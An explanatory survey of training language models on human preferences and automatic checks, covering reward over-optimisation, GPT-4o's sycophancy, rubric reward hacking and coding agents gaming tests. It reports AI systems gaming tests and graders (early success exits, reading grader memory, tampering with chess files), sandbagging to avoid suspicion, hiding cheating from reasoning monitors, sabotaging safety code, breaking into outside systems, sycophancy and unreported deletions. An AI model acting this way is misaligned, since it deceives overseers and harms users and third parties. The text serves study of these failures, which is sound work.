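The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT models invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 against 41 per cent). Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The objective still differed from what Ouyang and colleagues wanted. They prioritised helpfulness when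 collecting the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what they really cared about.

### Preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Rearranged, it gives the reward for which a given assistant would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it disappears from their difference. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the assistant's own probabilities:

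L(θ) = −log σ(β log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − β log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)))

Here y₊ is the answer the person chose, y₋ is the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the example with β = 1, the second answer went from 10 to 23 per cent, a log ratio of 0.84, and the first went from 90 to 77 per cent, a log ratio of −0.16. The log ratios differ by 1, as do the rewards, so these probabilities imply that people prefer the second answer 73 per cent of the time.

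Developers can minimise this loss by gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons, without training a reward model or generating new answers. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning for summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Higher measured reward, worse answers

A reward model is a proxy for what people prefer, and training hard against it can make answers worse. Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised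 a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

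reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

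One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are therefore much noisier than the averages, and the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person.

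Random errors in the proxy explain only part of the pattern. Choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by chance, as it does with learned translation metrics. But if the errors follow a bell curve, this only slows the gain in quality and never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

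Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original model, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The problem therefore persists without a separate reward model, because the comparisons are still a limited sample of what people want.

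Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its mathematical model, the largest possible gain from M comparisons grows only as √(log M), so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 41 per cent. The KL divergence that developers should allow grows as log M, so ten times as much data justifies raising it by only 2.3.

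They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the rule explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the evidence supports slow growth much more strongly than it supports the exact formula. In these experiments, they reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train an assistant.

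### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The gold labels in all these experiments were correct by definition, but labels from real people may differ from what developers want. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over giving honest or sensible advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

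OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish results from retraining the model without each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy.

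The new version did well on standard evaluations before release, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. This was weak evidence of quality, because the trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which reflect much the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

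By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when the measured results are good.

### How a slight bias in the labels grows

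Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn labellers' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 10 per cent of the time. If labellers choose the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a penalty strength of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55. The assistant then agrees 86 per cent of the time.

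To find out how often rewards favour agreeing with the user, the researchers took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a chat model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Stronger optimisation therefore amplifies whichever tendency the reward favours, which on most of these questions was correcting the user.

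One remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. With the right amount, this provably stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. In practice, it requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

### Written principles and rubrics

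Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model judge answers against it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of principles and no human labels for harm. Anthropic's aims included making the rules visible and avoiding the need to collect new human feedback whenever the objective changed. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues report that this approach prevented models from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, behaviours that human feedback may miss. They also tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles are both useful.

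A rubric is more detailed, with separate criteria for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version of the method, a judge model marks each criterion j as met (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

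r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance (essential) and does not suggest waiting (pitfall), but misses the other two, scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66.

Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, worked best. It beat training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10 by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. The medical figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward in training and graded the test.

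A further experiment on medical questions separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

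A reference answer alone brought most of the improvement, and a good rubric added about 4 points. Rubrics also helped judges, especially small ones, agree with human preferences. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that when a program can check the answers to some questions, combining those checks with rubrics works better than using either alone.

### Errors that pass from judge to assistant

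An assistant trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

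| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

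A better judge did not fix every problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for what they included, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding faults or on checking that claims were true, so adding material was an easy way to gain reward. The panel also consists of models and may miss some of the same faults as the judges, but the same three models gave both verdicts, so the reversal must come from the rubric.

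To observe reward hacking directly, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed layout. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its score without the bonus stalled or fell. One model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4.

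Models learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared often in good answers. On one set of tasks, they began exploiting the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Training first reinforces the feature along with the real improvements that accompany it, much as image classifiers pick up shortcuts.

According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at every training step, so that the assistant never trains on the same rubric twice. *Rubric Dropout* also compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount cannot make one set of scores rise while the other falls, so a widening gap is evidence that the assistant is exploiting the judge. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics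 before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults and updating the rubric as the assistant changes, but they have not yet tested whether this would keep answers short and accurate.

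## Coding agents and other systems rewarded by automatic checks

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. Developers train such agents largely on automatic checks, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. A check costs much less than having a person compare outputs, and a flattering tone does not affect the result. But training on a check reinforces everything that passes, including work no programmer would accept. Two systems that learned to play video games show on a small scale how such training can go wrong.

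### A boat race and a coin

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with the game's score as its reward, which OpenAI assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

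The points for targets are what DeepMind (2020) calls a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best. One design avoids this by paying only for changes in some measure of progress Φ:

reward for moving from s to s′ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the distance covered along the course, a boat that goes from 400 to 460 metres and back gains 60 points and then loses them, so circling earns nothing. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that the last approach could also go wrong. For example, if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, an agent might treat it as unimportant in settings where the consequences are more serious.

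In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward matched the intended goal, since the coin was worth 10 and everything else 0, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal.

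The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The first agent could have scored slightly higher merely because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Changing the training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, even though this gives them little extra reward for seeking the coin. If an agent always survives and collects 55 per cent of randomly placed coins by running to the right, its average reward is 9.91, compared with 10 for an agent that heads for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over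 the last fifth of the level was also enough for agents to find them anywhere.

A little variety in training does not always stop agents from learning the wrong goal. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Either choice was consistent with the training reward, which did not distinguish colour from shape.

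Coding agents can have either of two problems seen in game-playing agents. The CoinRun agents learned a shortcut, much as image classifiers do, and the remedy was more varied data. The CoastRunners agent already had the best strategy for its reward, so more boat races of the same kind would not have helped.

### Training on checked answers

The best-known public account of training a language model on checked answers is *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Its simplest model, R1-Zero, started as a pretrained model and was then trained on problems with checkable answers. The first reward was for correct answers. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran its code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not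 use a learned reward model to judge answers because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

The method is GRPO, a form of policy gradient. For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is the reward relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With 16 attempts, and a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the advantages are:

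| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The full objective is

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ)] − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping keeps this ratio close to 1 so that one batch cannot change the model too much. The last term is the usual penalty for departing from a reference model. Training reinforces every token in a passing answer equally, including those in a mistaken line of reasoning that the model later corrected. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so developers need problems of intermediate difficulty.

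On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not explicitly taught it to. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, but this did not affect the reward for correct answers. DeepSeek first trained the final R1 model on a few thousand readable examples, and later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy.

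### New abilities or more reliable ones

Since this training can reinforce only solutions that a model already finds occasionally, it may do no more than make the model more reliable at what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

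pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained on checked answers solved more problems than the original models when both had one attempt at each, but the original models usually solved more when both had dozens or hundreds. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model still cannot solve the second.

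One objection is that a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that the trained models stay ahead when both the reasoning and the answer must be right. Lucky guesses cannot fully explain the pattern, though, because Yue and colleagues saw a similar one in programming, where guessing a whole working program is practically impossible.

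Training for longer may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original could not solve, however many attempts it had. Practice on problems that a model sometimes solves can improve skills it needs for others, and once it solves one of those, training can reinforce that solution too.

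DeepSeek's results suggest that the starting model matters a great deal. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on checked answers brought it to 47.0 per cent on AIME, while fine-tuning the same model on solutions from R1 brought it to 72.6 per cent. The studies from 2025 are good evidence that much of the early gain came from reliability. But they mostly used relatively short training and models far smaller than today's best, so they are weak evidence of any limit on what longer training can add.

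### Passing the tests without doing the work

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a sorting function and gives it three lists as tests. The agent can write a function that sorts, or one that looks up the three expected outputs in a table. Both earn the full reward, but the second is reward hacking, which Anthropic also calls specification gaming.

Even a rare hack can spread quickly. Suppose a model cheats in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass 20 per cent of the time. If each round of training makes the model reproduce its passing attempts, and the honest pass rate does not improve, cheats make up about 0.5 per cent of attempts after one round, 11 per cent after three and 76 per cent after five. If honest attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, the share is still below 0.2 per cent after five rounds. Hard tasks with weak checks therefore carry the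 most risk. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with a similar pattern, in which models found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more and more.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning agent that learned during training to end the program with a success code before all the tests had run, or to raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. A second model that read the agent's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of these two hacks, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only its actions. Penalising the agent for reasoning about hacks reduced cheating at first. With further training, the agent still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which made the cheating harder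 to detect.

The evaluation group METR reported several cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster version of a calculation. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. On a set of research tasks in which the agent could see how the scoring worked, o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of runs. On a larger set where it generally could not, the rate was 0.7 per cent. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten, so a lack of information about the user's intention did not cause the cheating, at least in those cases.

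Agents also find loopholes outside programming. Ward (2026) describes an experiment in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. o3 interfered with the game's files or software in 88 per cent of runs and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to interfere in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

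When a program passes its tests, it is often hard to tell whether the coding agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must then fail the tests, so every pass counts as cheating. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. The conflict may make this figure higher than it would be in ordinary work, because an agent could treat the tests as more authoritative than the instructions.

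An agent can also pass a sound test by finding the answer somewhere. The American standards agency NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a common test for coding agents, come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the existing fix.

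More capable models have found subtler methods. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model was supposed to speed up some training code, but it arranged the code so that the timed part only looked up a result. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic removed such runs from the published scores.

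An agent trying to pass a test can affect systems outside it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### How learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

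In the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learned to cheat on tests, the problem spread beyond them. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through extra documents or in its prompt, and trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks where those methods would work. The model learned to use them, for example by ending the program early with a success code or returning an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with.

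At about the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing checks, although nobody had rewarded it for behaving badly there. It expressed harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

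IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that after ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it acts over many steps. The article attributes this to the model detecting when it was being observed. A simpler explanation is that the safety training contained only chats, and the good behaviour did not generalise to very different inputs.

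The most effective remedies included preventing the cheating altogether and making the safety training more varied. A third method, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the instructions during training saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. According to The Decoder, strict warnings against cheating led to far more misbehaviour.

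The same reward can probably reinforce different tendencies, depending on the instructions. If the instructions forbid cheating but the model is rewarded for it anyway, training strengthens whatever makes the model disregard instructions, and in the text it learned from, people who cheat often also lie. The model can earn the same reward while following instructions if they allow the cheat. The reversal under strict warnings is good evidence for this explanation, since the rewarded action was the same in both cases. However, the researchers had told the model about the hacks and chosen tasks where they worked, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in normal training.

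Anthropic now trains Claude with inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat during training. This leaves the model with a habit of cheating, so developers still have to close the loopholes. According to InternetUA, a study Anthropic published in August 2026 again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In October, MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) covered the company's further work on correcting such models.

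Cheating can spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, in which the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat had been accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
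| New task, after an earlier accepted cheat | 70% |
| New task, after an earlier empty record | 32% |

The 33 per cent figure should be read with some caution, because these agents had read that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and some models may have taken this as permission. The comparisons are more informative. Within networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Developers who let agents share their work therefore need to remove a cheat from the record, since labelling it as rejected does little to prevent further cheating.

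### Reward-seeking

A model that skips difficult tests may have learned only a habit, or it may represent what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second case reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as the CoinRun agents looked faultless while the coin was at the end of the level.

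To tell the difference, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward one style of programming, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the accompanying blog post, defines the grader gap for a style f as

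gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second uses it 20 per cent of the time, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. Both copies read about both styles equally often, so a general increase in a style's use cannot produce a gap. Putting the same claims in the prompt works less well, because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 chose the user's style after reasoning that the contrast was a test.

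The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run designed only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could not finish without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
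| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the documents had led it to expect. On 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, though the growth varied between evaluations. Gaps between other parties changed much less. The promise results are complicated by the fact that both sets of documents made the early version much more honest than before, probably because they discussed honesty so much. This affects the two rates more than the difference between them.

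One check used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly, changed far less. The method also correctly identified which party each of three specially trained models favoured.

A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues chose striking examples, and o3 went through further training before its release. But the measurements are strong evidence that reward-seeking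 can grow as a side effect of training for capability. Reward-seeking is also hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend.

### How often current agents cheat

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It defined cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The true rates of cheating could be higher, because the institute searched the records with a language model that may have missed some cases.

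*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect whether an agent has used one. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents hacks that the warning does not mention.

The widest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

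| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because an average of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. The difference between 1 and 60 per cent is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating. The results do not show how, since a low rate could come from better checks in training, from inoculation or from a model that detects when it is being tested. A reward-seeking model would also be expected to have a low rate if it predicted that the grader would penalise cheating.

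User reports are much less systematic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can report only what they notice, so these reports can't be used to estimate how common cheating is in everyday work.

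### When the check is a proof

Tests run a program on only a few inputs, so a bad program can pass. A bad proof is much less likely to get past a proof checker. Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any argument with a gap, however convincing it sounds. The training system also has to reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for a missing step or add new assumptions, so that a model can earn the reward only by proving the statement.

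DeepMind used this reward to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove the translated statements. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but this does little harm in training because AlphaProof can still learn from a correct proof of a mistranslated problem. People translated the contest problems by hand.

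The remaining gap is between the formal statement and its intended meaning. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal version says that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. A careless translator might instead write that there is a larger p such that if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any larger p that isn't prime satisfies this version, such as p = 24 for N = 10. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that made no progress on the conjecture. Lean's conventions can cause similar mismatches. When 3 and 5 are natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative.

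Developers can apply the same method to software by asking an agent for a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list can be validly proved to meet it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A table of three memorised answers then can't pass, because the proof must cover every possible list. A person can read those two conditions in a minute, while checking the program by hand might take hours. But much software has to be convenient, clear or pleasant to use, and nobody knows how to state those requirements in a form a proof checker can use.
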